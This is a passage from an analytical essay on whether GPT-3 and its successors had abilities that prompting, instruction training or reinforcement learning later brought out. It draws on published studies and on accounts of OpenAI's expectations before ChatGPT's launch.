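A crude clue may be enough for the first, such as the fact that "Obama" and "prime number" seldom occur in the same sentence. The reader argued that the model would need to understand the subject to overcome the second.

This seems right. The new prompts show that GPT-3 had some information about which questions were odd and did not use it when the prompt gave no hint that objecting was allowed, but they do not show that it understood bridges or countries. Hofstadter later became much more worried about AI. In the 2023 interview discussed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he called the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people "terrifying". Stronger models existed by then, so his change of mind is not evidence about the GPT-3 he had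 tested.

### What a failed prompt proves

Gwern, an independent writer who began experimenting with GPT-3 in June 2020, summarized the general lesson in the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Gwern compared GPT-3's critics to a psychologist who gives an IQ test to a child who is sulking or barely speaks the language. A child is unlikely to do well on such a test by accident but can easily do badly, so a low score may be weak evidence of the child's ability.

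Gwern advised imagining that a person had already written the text you want, and giving the model its opening. To get a simple summary, for example, a user could begin the prompt by writing that a second-grader had asked what a passage means. This is very similar to the Moon-landing request that GPT-3 answered with more requests. Gwern also got poems, parodies and dialogues from the unmodified model. With a good prompt, about one poem in five, or perhaps one in three, was worth showing to others, whereas GPT-2 had needed 50 to 100 attempts to produce one.

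OpenAI's own researchers had also underrated GPT-3 on some tasks. GPT-3 did worse than chance on one of their benchmarks, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Gwern reports that better prompts raised the score above 70%, compared with 85% for the best systems. For translation from French, a prompt with ten examples did worse than one that only labelled the two languages, apparently because the model treated the examples as a story to continue. Putting commas in large numbers improved its arithmetic. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern also wrote that researchers had shown remarkably little interest when OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and that the standard benchmark scores would not lead a reader to expect the model's creative writing.

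Gwern's principle is right about single failures, but successes need checking too. The forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* raised the concern that users who retry and edit until they like the result will fool themselves about what the model can do. One contributor added that people like to share good samples and that critics like to share bad ones even more.

Tests can also provide evidence that a model lacks an ability. Gwern gave GPT-3 a task with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and looked at the probability it assigned to each. The probabilities stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained. A model that has an ability but shows it badly should usually lean at least slightly towards the right answer. The even split is therefore much better evidence than one silly reply, though it doesn't prove that no prompt could have worked.

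### Writing out the steps

The most convincing case of a hidden ability comes from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. For example, a model might have to work out how many books are on a library's shelves if the library starts with 4 shelves of 18 books each, and readers then borrow 25 books and return 9.

If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the model has to produce 56 immediately. A network like GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it has to multiply, subtract and add in a single pass, without writing down the intermediate results. Suppose instead that it first writes "4 shelves with 18 books each hold 72 books." It can then read the 72 when it predicts the next sentence, "After readers borrow 25, there are 47 left." After that, it only has to add 9 to 47. The model has split one hard prediction into three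 easy ones with no change to its parameters.

The method can still fail, because a mistake in an early step usually ruins the later ones. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets all three right about 86% of the time ($0.95^3$). That is a large improvement for a model that can rarely give the answer in one step.

Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google described the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They placed eight problems with written-out solutions before each new problem and tested several models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. With this prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, beat the previous best result. That result came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained specifically for such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. The worked solutions helped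 large models but did little or nothing for small ones.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues then showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the worked solutions were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. This raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. An irrelevant phrase in the same place, such as "Abrakadabra!", did not help.

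Adding five words to the prompt raised performance by 61 percentage points in a model that customers had been able to use since March 2022. Under the definition with a budget, this method uses almost none of that budget once somebody has found it. But text-davinci-002, like InstructGPT before it, had been through instruction training, which may be part of the reason it responded so well to a short request. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what the GPT-3 of 2020 could do.

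### Did game players find it first?

According to one story, players of AI Dungeon found the method in 2020. They had the opportunity, because the game gave them indirect access to GPT-3 while OpenAI still had a waiting list. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) notes that the company behind the game had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but that players could get it to discuss anything with the right inputs. In one essay, Gwern describes a simple maths problem that GPT-3 could not solve in one step, but did solve when people turned it into a dialogue with Holo, a character from Japanese animation. Gwern kept revising the essay after 2020, so it does not establish when this happened.

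After ChatGPT's launch, people on an online forum argued about whether the delay had mattered. One side said that a small circle around AI Dungeon had known the trick a few years before it spread, and that the delay had slowed AI a great deal. Once the method was public, laboratories began training models on step-by-step solutions, and the better results attracted attention and investment.

The other side doubted that the idea came from the game. They argued that anyone who wants a model to do maths will think of asking for the steps, and that people inside the laboratories had discussed doing so many times. In their view, the technique became popular around the time of PaLM because models had only then become good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect on the pace of progress.

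Wei and colleagues' finding that small models gain little from the method partly supports the second view. But GPT-3 was already large in 2020, so it may well have been able to benefit from the method before most researchers were using it. A few solved problems don't show how often the dialogue trick worked. The players had found a large elicitation gap about a year and a half before Google published the method if the trick worked most of the time, but only a curiosity if it worked one time in ten. To find out, someone would have to run the original GPT-3 on a full benchmark with a prompt from that time.

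### Why untested skills stay unseen

Companies that build AI models often don't know what their models can do, and Ganguli, Jack Clark and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic explained why. A model's overall prediction error falls smoothly as its size, training data and computing power increase, so developers can forecast it before training. Individual skills are much harder to predict. The team compared this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. The overall error is an average over an enormous variety of text, and any one skill affects only a tiny part of it.

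When asked to add two three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. A model with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small models would have had little reason to expect the full model's score. Some skills also go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for them, because a user can type anything.

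Other researchers called such skills "emergent", and their work produced the list of 137 that Clark cited shortly before ChatGPT's launch. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged the idea in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. If a sum counts as right only when every digit is right, the score can stay near zero while the model steadily improves.

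As a simplification, suppose each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently with probability $q$. It then gets the whole sum right with probability $q^3$, so $q$ is the cube root of the reported score.

| Size of model | Sums completely right | Implied share of digits right |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion parameters | Under 1% | Under 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
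| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The last column rises much more gradually than the middle one. The real calculation is more complicated because GPT-3's tokens do not correspond to single digits and its errors are not independent. But Schaeffer and colleagues found smoother improvement when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers.

For someone who needs correct sums, the jump from 8% to 80% is still real, however gradually the underlying ability improved. But the reply affects how to interpret a low score. A model that scores 1% may be making steady progress that a tester who looks only at complete answers won't see. This problem differs from a bad prompt, because partial credit would have revealed a small model's progress but would not have made the model more useful as a calculator.

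### A hidden ability under controlled conditions

It is hard to separate what GPT-3 learned in training from what a prompt adds, partly because nobody outside OpenAI can check all of its training data. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small image generators on simple pictures they had made themselves. They trained a model on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each kind. Then they prompted it for a small blue circle, which was not in its training data.

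Early in training, the model tended to produce something it had already seen, such as a large blue circle. Later it learned to combine small size with the colour blue. The team tracked this with separate classifiers for the colour and size of the generated images. At a certain point in training, the model's progress turned sharply towards small blue circles.

Park and colleagues also tried to produce the image by altering the numbers inside the network instead of the prompt. This worked substantially earlier in training than the ordinary prompt did, starting at the same point as the sharp turn. For a while, the model could make small blue circles, but the ordinary prompt did not produce them. They compare this to a bilingual person who speaks only one of their languages unless the situation calls for the other.

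This is good evidence that a model can develop an ability and the means of calling it up at different times. The model could not have copied a small blue circle from its training data, because the data contained none. The researchers acknowledge that it is a hypothesis that the same thing happens in large language models. The gap also appeared partway through training and closed as training continued, whereas GPT-3 was a finished product. OpenAI's customers could not have intervened inside the network as these researchers did, so people working only with prompts may be unable to bring out a hidden ability of this kind.

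### How much comes from the prompter

A natural objection is that a clever prompt contains its writer's cleverness. The National Academies slides, which draw on work by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, include a "mirror hypothesis", that a language model reflects the intelligence of whoever is talking to it.

This criticism is fair for some of the cases above. Like the hint about Columbus's death, asking whether a mixture of juices is dangerous or safe gives away what is being tested. Warning GPT-3 about nonsense questions gives away less, but the odds calculation shows that the warning may account for much of the improvement.

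The objection is much weaker against "Let's think step by step". Kojima and colleagues used the same words for every problem, with no numbers, hints or indication of which operations to use, so even someone who could not solve the problem could add the phrase. The prompter contributes only the general knowledge that writing out steps helps, and the model has to work out the solution. Wei and colleagues' eight worked solutions contribute somewhat more because they demonstrate a style of reasoning, but they were also the same for every question.

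The first premise is well supported for multi-step arithmetic in text-davinci-002 and less well supported for common sense in the original GPT-3. Neither ability is quite what made ChatGPT popular, since most people did not come to it for school arithmetic. For everyday writing, the best evidence from 2020 is Gwern's collection of poems, parodies and summaries. It shows that a patient and skilled user could get good text from the base model, but not how often an ordinary user would have done so. The complaint that Marcus and Davis made in MIT Technology Review still applies to the ordinary user, who typed a question once and could not tell whether a bad answer came from the model or the wording.

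### What has changed since

Chain-of-thought prompts help less now than they did in 2022. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested them on newer models in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). With models that do not reason at length by default, asking for steps usually raised the average score a little, but it also made the answers more variable and sometimes caused mistakes on questions the model would otherwise have got right. With reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering, the prompts helped little or not at all and made users wait longer.

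This is probably because developers have built the trick into their models. Many models now write out steps without being asked, so a user who has never heard of chain-of-thought prompting still gets most of the benefit. In 2026, people looking for unused ability therefore tend to spend less effort on special phrases and more on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it make repeated attempts.

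## Whether instruction training revealed abilities or added them

Prompting experiments do not change a model's parameters, but instruction training does, so it may have given GPT-3 new abilities or only made existing ones easier to reach. If the abilities were already there, the overhang dates back to 2020 and GPT-3's early critics missed a great deal, but if the training created them, the critics described GPT-3 fairly.

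### InstructGPT against a well-prompted GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) in the three stages described earlier: example answers, a reward model built from rankings, and reinforcement learning. They then had contractors compare the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data they had excluded from training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

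The small model's win is weak evidence about which model had greater abilities. With 1.3 billion parameters, it had almost certainly absorbed fewer facts than the model with 175 billion. It won because it usually attempted the request, and the contractors were judging how good a reply was for the person who asked. Their preferences can therefore show that training made a model more useful without showing that it made the model more capable.

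A comparison with a better-prompted GPT-3 is more informative. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix to add to every request so that GPT-3 would treat the request as an instruction. The team kept the prefix whose outputs scored highest with the reward model. InstructGPT won 71% of the time (±4 points) against GPT-3 with this prefix, compared with 85% without it.

The reward model's own formula gives a rough way to compare the two figures. It assumes that the odds of preferring one answer depend on the difference between two scores, so a win rate $p$ corresponds to a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

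$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx 1.73,\qquad \ln\frac{0.71}{0.29}\approx 0.90.$$

On that assumption, the prefix closed a little under half of the gap, or between about a quarter and two thirds with the margins of error included. Two hours of searching for a prompt recovered a good part of what the contractors valued in the training. A longer search might have recovered more, so the remaining gap is an upper limit on what the training added, at least by this measure.

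Most of these prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because customers had written them for early versions of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, and the results barely changed.

OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large collections of public benchmark tasks with instructions attached. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and worse than a GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' example answers to about 13,000 prompts. If the training mainly added skills, one would expect a million examples to add more of them. The contractors' examples probably did better because they resembled what customers wanted.

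The best evidence that the abilities came first is that InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages, even though more than 96% of the data used for its instruction training was in English. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments in French, much as it had done with the Moon request, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT can hardly have learned French from so few examples, so its French must have come from GPT-3. The instruction training taught it to treat a request as something to carry out, and this carried over from English to other languages. Questions about computer code showed the same pattern. According to Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting.

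Instruction training did not reliably teach InstructGPT to reject false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe doing so helps the brain come out of its altered state. The team suspected this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. Yet in 2020 users had already used suitable prompts to get GPT-3, which had no instruction training, to reject many nonsense questions. InstructGPT did worse here with a plain question than GPT-3 did with a good prompt, so instruction training had left some of the capability overhang in place.

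### Why OpenAI said the training "unlocks" abilities

In January 2022 OpenAI wrote that one way to think of instruction training is that it "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. OpenAI reasoned that the procedure had a limited ability to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the computing and data that went into GPT-3's original training.

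The computing figures in Ouyang and colleagues' paper support this. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion calculations a second. Training the largest model on example answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, which together is 1.8% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself.

InstructGPT's extra training used only about 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training. That limits how much the model could have learned in total, so it is a good argument that InstructGPT didn't learn history or French in the extra training. It is a weaker argument about any single skill. Recognising a request and answering it may be a small enough skill to learn with that much computing.

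The design of the reinforcement learning gives another reason to expect little that was new. The algorithm did not simply maximise the reward model's score $r(x,y)$. It maximised, on average over the model's answers,

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model trained only on example answers, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is its probability under the model now in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers added the penalty to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, but it also makes unfamiliar answers expensive. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 50% costs $\beta\ln 50$, or about $3.9\beta$. Raising it to 50% from one in a billion costs about $20\beta$. The procedure thus favoured answers that the model already gave now and then.

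In February 2023, rpglover64 asked LessWrong users what instruction training had done to GPT-3 (*What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*). Another user, Jozdien, replied that the base model could already follow instructions but that the ability was "veiled behind the more general interface", and posted an example. The example supported the claim, though Jozdien pointed out that GPT-3 began to repeat itself and invent new questions after a few lines. The base model could follow instructions in the sense that a simple prompt got it to do so, but the ability did not last long enough for much of a conversation.

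Ouyang and colleagues found that instruction training also lowered scores on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French, an effect they called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. A procedure that only revealed abilities would not have lowered these scores, so "unlocking" is at best a simplification of training that moved the model towards one kind of behaviour and away from others.

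### Code, feedback and dialogue

ChatGPT differed from the GPT-3 of 2020 in more than its instruction training. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested six OpenAI models on 21 datasets. Because some of these models were built from others, comparing them can help separate the effects of some of the changes.

The original GPT-3, called davinci, had two kinds of descendant. OpenAI trained it on human-written answers and on the model's own best-rated outputs to make text-davinci-001. OpenAI also made code-davinci-002, a base model trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of computer code. It then applied the same kind of instruction training to code-davinci-002 to make text-davinci-002. Reinforcement learning produced text-davinci-003, and further work on chat produced gpt-3.5-turbo, which Ye and colleagues treat as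 ChatGPT. Developers could use gpt-3.5-turbo by March 2023, but it may not be identical to the model that OpenAI launched in November 2022.

The table gives percentage scores on four of the tests. In each cell, the first number is the score with instructions alone, and the second is the score when the prompt also contained three solved examples.

| Model | Do two questions mean the same? | Label the parts of speech | Find the answer in a passage | What does the pronoun refer to? |
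|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base model) | 38 → 79 | 47 → 86 | 84 → 87 | 51 → 57 |
| text-davinci-001 | 36 → 65 | no usable answers | 73 → 85 | 52 → 51 |
| text-davinci-002 | 63 → 80 | 71 → 79 | 79 → 83 | 61 → 62 |
| text-davinci-003 | 81 → 83 | 75 → 84 | 67 → 90 | 62 → 63 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 79 → 81 | no usable answers → 77 | 55 → 81 | 66 → 58 |

With instructions alone, code-davinci-002 scored only 38% on the question-matching test, below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Three examples raised its score to 79%, level with gpt-3.5-turbo's score without examples. The pattern was the same on the parts-of-speech test. In these cases, instruction training made the examples unnecessary but hardly raised the best achievable score. The pronoun test may be an exception, since text-davinci-002 stayed five points ahead of the base model even when both had examples.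 But Ye and colleagues tested the base models on only 100 questions per dataset, so a lead that small could easily be due to chance.

Comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002 points to a different change, the base model, because OpenAI used the same method on both but started from different base models. Without examples, the newer model scored 27 points higher on question matching. On pronouns it scored 61%, while the older model did no better than guessing, even with examples. OpenAI did not publish the differences between the two series, so the gains may have come from the computer code in the newer base model's training data, better text, longer training, or instruction training on different tasks.

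Text-davinci-001 had already been through instruction training, so the comparison does not show that the GPT-3 of 2020 lacked these abilities. Ye and colleagues report that davinci, the base model for text-davinci-001, performed well on the pronoun test and gave effective answers when matching sentences, even without examples. The evidence of an overhang is clearer for the 2022 models, because code-davinci-002 could match questions and label parts of speech about as well as its successors with three examples in its prompt.

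Reinforcement learning seems to have added little on these tests. Ye and colleagues concluded that it made answers more human-like without directly improving performance. They wrote in one part of their summary that text-davinci-003 was worse than text-davinci-002 at matching sentences, but in another that it was the best of all the models. The scores suggest that its advantage depended on whether it was given examples. On question matching, it was 18 points ahead without examples and only 3 ahead with them.

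Training for chat appears to have made the scores worse, but much of this comes from the marking. The reading test has short answers and gives credit for overlapping words. If the expected answer is "Neil Armstrong" and a model writes "The commander of Apollo 11 was Neil Armstrong", then, ignoring "the", two of its seven words match. Precision is 2/7 and recall is 1, so the score, their harmonic mean, is

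$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\frac{2}{7}\cdot 1}{\frac{2}{7}+1}\approx 44\%$$

for a perfectly good reply. A stricter version of the test, which requires an exact match, would give it zero. With three examples to show that it should answer in a word or two, gpt-3.5-turbo rose from 55% to 81%.

Anyone who followed only scores like these would have seen no large improvement when ChatGPT appeared, and might have seen a slight decline. That is consistent with the claim that its abilities already existed, but also with the claim that the tests missed the abilities that mattered, since none of them required a model to write a story, explain something to a child or keep track of a conversation. Dialogue training was aimed at those uses, so this comparison can't show how much the training added.

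Ye and colleagues also unintentionally reproduced the Moon-landing problem on a larger scale. Davinci gave gradable answers on many of the datasets when the prompt ended with the word "Answer", but the share of usable replies fell sharply on most datasets when they removed it. They took this as evidence that davinci did not understand instructions. One could equally say that davinci often needed only one extra word to give a usable reply, and that most people in 2020 had no reason to type it.

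### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the strongest form of the idea that instruction training adds little to a model, calling it the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in its original training, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

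The LIMA team collected 1,000 prompts with responses. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses were all written in the style of a helpful assistant. According to the abstract reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024), the team trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples without reinforcement learning or human rankings. *OpenScholar* also mentions URIAL, a later method that aims for a similar effect with no further training.

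The 1,000 answers cannot have supplied much of the model's knowledge. But the hypothesis also covers capabilities such as arithmetic, and good conversation is a poor test of those.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested that part. It compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics problems or multi-step questions. The task-specific models did far better on their own tasks. Learning an assistant's style is therefore not enough to get the best mathematics out of a base model.

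This counts against the word "superficial", but it doesn't show that the training added the mathematical ability. A thousand worked problems could have brought out reasoning that the base model already had but rarely used. Telling these apart requires knowing how often the base model solved such problems before the training.

### What later reasoning models can tell us

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied the training behind reasoning models, in which a computer checks whether a final answer is right (or whether a program passes its tests) and reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely. Many people assumed that models discovered new ways of reasoning through this training. Yue and colleagues compared the models' pass@k before and after it, with up to 1,024 attempts at each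 problem.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available base model, on difficult competition mathematics. These are its scores on problems that were not in the training set:

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt, on average | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on a single attempt, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at least once over repeated attempts. The pattern held for other models, for programming and for problems with pictures. On one set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a sample of programming problems, however, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model never solved.

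To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school-level problems, the base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound from start to finish. In the competition set, the same was true for 5 of 6. The sample is small, but it is good evidence that most of the successes were not lucky guesses.

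This result arises partly because the training can only reinforce correct answers that the model has produced. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 8 attempts each time the problem comes up, as in Yue and colleagues' main experiments. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.999^8$, or about 0.8%, so the training has a correct answer to reinforce about once in every 125 times the problem comes up. If the model never solves the problem, there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point, that the problems most in need of new reasoning give no signal, but argues that training with a curriculum can get past this limit. Its test is whether problems that were out of reach become solvable with the same large number of attempts, which is a fair way to tell whether the boundary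 has moved.

By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions can add abilities when those solutions contain them. Yue and colleagues compared a base model with a version trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The trained version stayed clearly ahead however many attempts they allowed, because DeepSeek-R1's solutions included some that the base model would not have found.

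*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) disputes the idea that reinforcement learning itself adds nothing. It argues that training on simple subtasks can make a model capable of long chains of reasoning that were absent before. As a hypothetical example, suppose a base model can do every step of a 20-step problem, but gets each one right only half the time. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million, so even a test with 256 attempts has only about a one in 4,000 chance of finding a solution. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem on the first attempt 12% of the time.

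The numbers fit either description of this change, as a new ability or as a more reliable use of old ones. The disagreement is partly about how many attempts a base model should get before people conclude that it can't do something, which is the budget problem again. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the matter as debated. It discusses a finding that starting a model's answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for the model Qwen3, recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The word "Answer" had a very similar effect on davinci.

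The same mechanism applies to InstructGPT in 2022, because its reinforcement learning also worked on answers that the model itself had written and penalized unlikely ones. The percentages don't carry over, because they come from small models of a later generation on problems with checkable answers, whereas InstructGPT's rewards came from a model of human preferences and most of its requests had no single right answer.

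Text-davinci-002 learned partly from example answers written by OpenAI's contractors and partly from highly rated model outputs. The contractors' answers could have taught it something new, whereas a model that learns from its own best outputs learns to do more often what it can already do.

### Right one time in five

All of this depends on counting an occasional success as evidence of an ability. Many people would object that an ability has to be reliable. Nobody would say that a pharmacist can fill prescriptions if only one in five comes out right. On this view, people who tried GPT-3 once or twice and concluded that it couldn't do what they asked were right, and instruction training added an ability by making the model reliable.

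Whether instruction training revealed abilities or added them depends on whether the user can check the results. Gwern found that perhaps one in five of GPT-3's poems was good, but a reader can throw out the bad ones in a few minutes, so GPT-3 could help someone who wanted a poem. If only one in five of its answers about the dose of a medicine were right, someone who couldn't check them would be worse off than with no answer.

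Reliability matters most when several replies have to be good in a row. A model that gives a good reply 20% of the time will give five in a row about once in 3,000 tries, while one that gives a good reply 90% of the time will do it in 59% of tries. A user of the base model would therefore have seen many good replies but almost never a good conversation. ChatGPT's ability to converse was new to that user, even if the base model could have produced any single one of its replies.

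InstructGPT was still not dependable. Ouyang and colleagues report that when customers' tasks required it to stick to the text they supplied, it made something up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. If errors are independent, the chance of five answers in a row with nothing made up rose from 7% to 31%. Both models had the facts in the prompt, so training had made the model much better at using those facts rather than supplying new ones.

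The objection therefore defends people who said that GPT-3 was not fit to use, but it gives less support to those who thought its failures showed that something essential was missing. Success rates of 20% and zero may be equally useless to a customer, but they support very different predictions. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to work on, and once it has them it may need very little training. On an easier mathematics test, Yue and colleagues' base model averaged 34.5% on a single attempt and found a correct answer to 96% of the problems within 256 attempts. After 150 steps of training, its single-attempt average was 74%. Someone who knew only the 34.5% figure would have expected the model to remain mediocre at mathematics for some time, but the 96% figure gave good reason to expect a sharp improvement soon.

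## What the companies with prototypes believed

The people best placed to know what language models could do in 2022 worked at the companies building them. They could try unreleased models as often as they liked, so lack of access cannot explain anything they missed. Their beliefs are therefore a demanding test of the overhang argument's second premise, that people who could test these systems underrated them.

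The companies' statements are easy to misread because a developer who says "we were surprised" may mean by how able the system was, how safe and accurate it was, or how many people wanted it. A company can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. Most of the accounts also date from after ChatGPT's launch, when the outcome was known, and come from people with employers and reputations to protect.

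### OpenAI's view of its own model

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in MIT Technology Review, draws on interviews with four people who had worked on ChatGPT. Leike said ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously", and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that standard benchmarks showed little difference between the models, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable.

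"Almost a year" is a slight overstatement, since text-davinci-002 had been on sale for only eight months. Ye and colleagues found that the chat model scored no better overall than its predecessors, which fits Schulman's claim.

The claim that little had changed was useful to OpenAI because it also justified a light safety review. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team had not seen ChatGPT as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already out in the world. But outside tests support the claim too, so I see no good reason to doubt what the makers said about benchmark ability.

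They seem to have been less accurate about how much the conversational training helped users. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, described it as adding "some conversational data" to a familiar method, then conceded that the data turned out to have a big positive effect. It may have made the model much more useful to an ordinary person in the first minute, and OpenAI appears not to have known how much.

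People at OpenAI also doubted whether the model's answers were good enough. On a podcast from OpenAI (2025), Mark Chen, by then its chief research officer, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist in 2022, asked the model ten tough questions the night before the launch. As Chen remembers it, Sutskever found perhaps five of the answers acceptable, and people were still debating whether to go ahead.

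Ten questions are too few to measure a model's ability precisely. A model that could handle only a quarter of such questions would still get five or more right about 8% of the time, and one that could handle three quarters would get five or fewer right equally often. Sutskever had also chosen hard questions, whereas many of the first users wanted a recipe or a comic script, and any user who disliked an answer could ask again.

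Chen's own explanation was that people who build a model get used to it so quickly that they can no longer see it as a newcomer would. Agarwal had told Heaven much the same two years earlier. Someone who has used a model every day for months may predict quite accurately which questions it will answer and still forget how odd it seems to a newcomer that a model can answer any, so this mistake is different from underestimating the model's abilities. OpenAI's staff also had GPT-4 in development to compare ChatGPT with.

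Some insiders do seem to have underestimated what the model could do. Fedus told The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that ChatGPT "couldn't even do arithmetic". This is too harsh, since even text-davinci-002 had done well on multi-step arithmetic when asked to think step by step. Fedus was probably thinking of what happened when someone simply typed in a sum. His remark fairly describes most users' experience but understates the model's ability.

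### How many people OpenAI expected

OpenAI's misjudgement of demand is much clearer. Before the launch, employees guessed in a Slack poll how many users ChatGPT would get. According to The Verge, most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000, and when someone suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic that the highest guess in a betting pool on first-week users was 100,000.

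The two accounts differ on the highest guess, perhaps because they describe different occasions, and both come from what employees later told reporters. Either way, the actual figure for the first five days was at least 20 times what most people in the poll expected and 10 times the highest bet. Altman said he would have expected an order of magnitude less, which is also about 100,000.

People may misremember what they expected, but OpenAI's preparations also suggest that it did not expect a million users in a week. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the podcast BG2Pod that ChatGPT was free at first because OpenAI intended it as a demonstration and planned to wind it down after a month. On OpenAI's podcast, he recalled running out of graphics chips and database connections because nothing was set up to run a product. He told The Verge that he would certainly not have wanted to launch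 just before the winter holidays, as OpenAI did, if he had known ChatGPT would be a big deal.

The low expectations had some basis. Earlier general-purpose chatbots had mostly flopped, and The Verge reports that OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference that year to virtually no interest. Financial documents seen by Kahn projected just under $30 million in revenue for 2022, so OpenAI had not found a large market after more than two years of selling language models. The guesses in the poll were also close to the size of OpenAI's existing audience of tens of thousands of developers. I suspect that many employees expected ChatGPT to attract the same sort of people.

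OpenAI also had evidence from testers, but it was hard to interpret. The Verge describes a trial with about 50 friends and relatives of the team. Turley emailed each of them every day, and Fedus recalled that about 10%, or roughly five people, used the prototype daily. Two of them, both company founders, reportedly talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. At the time, many testers seemed to barely use it, but the team later saw that 10% as a sign that people would keep using it.

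The makers give different accounts of how testers felt. Brockman told Kahn that testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about. Schulman told Heaven that testers had positive impressions, and Fedus said that the private trial had given the team confidence that people might enjoy it. These accounts can all be true, since a person may like a chatbot and still not think of a reason to use it again. But Schulman had pushed for the release and Brockman had doubted it, so each may also better remember the testers who agreed with him.

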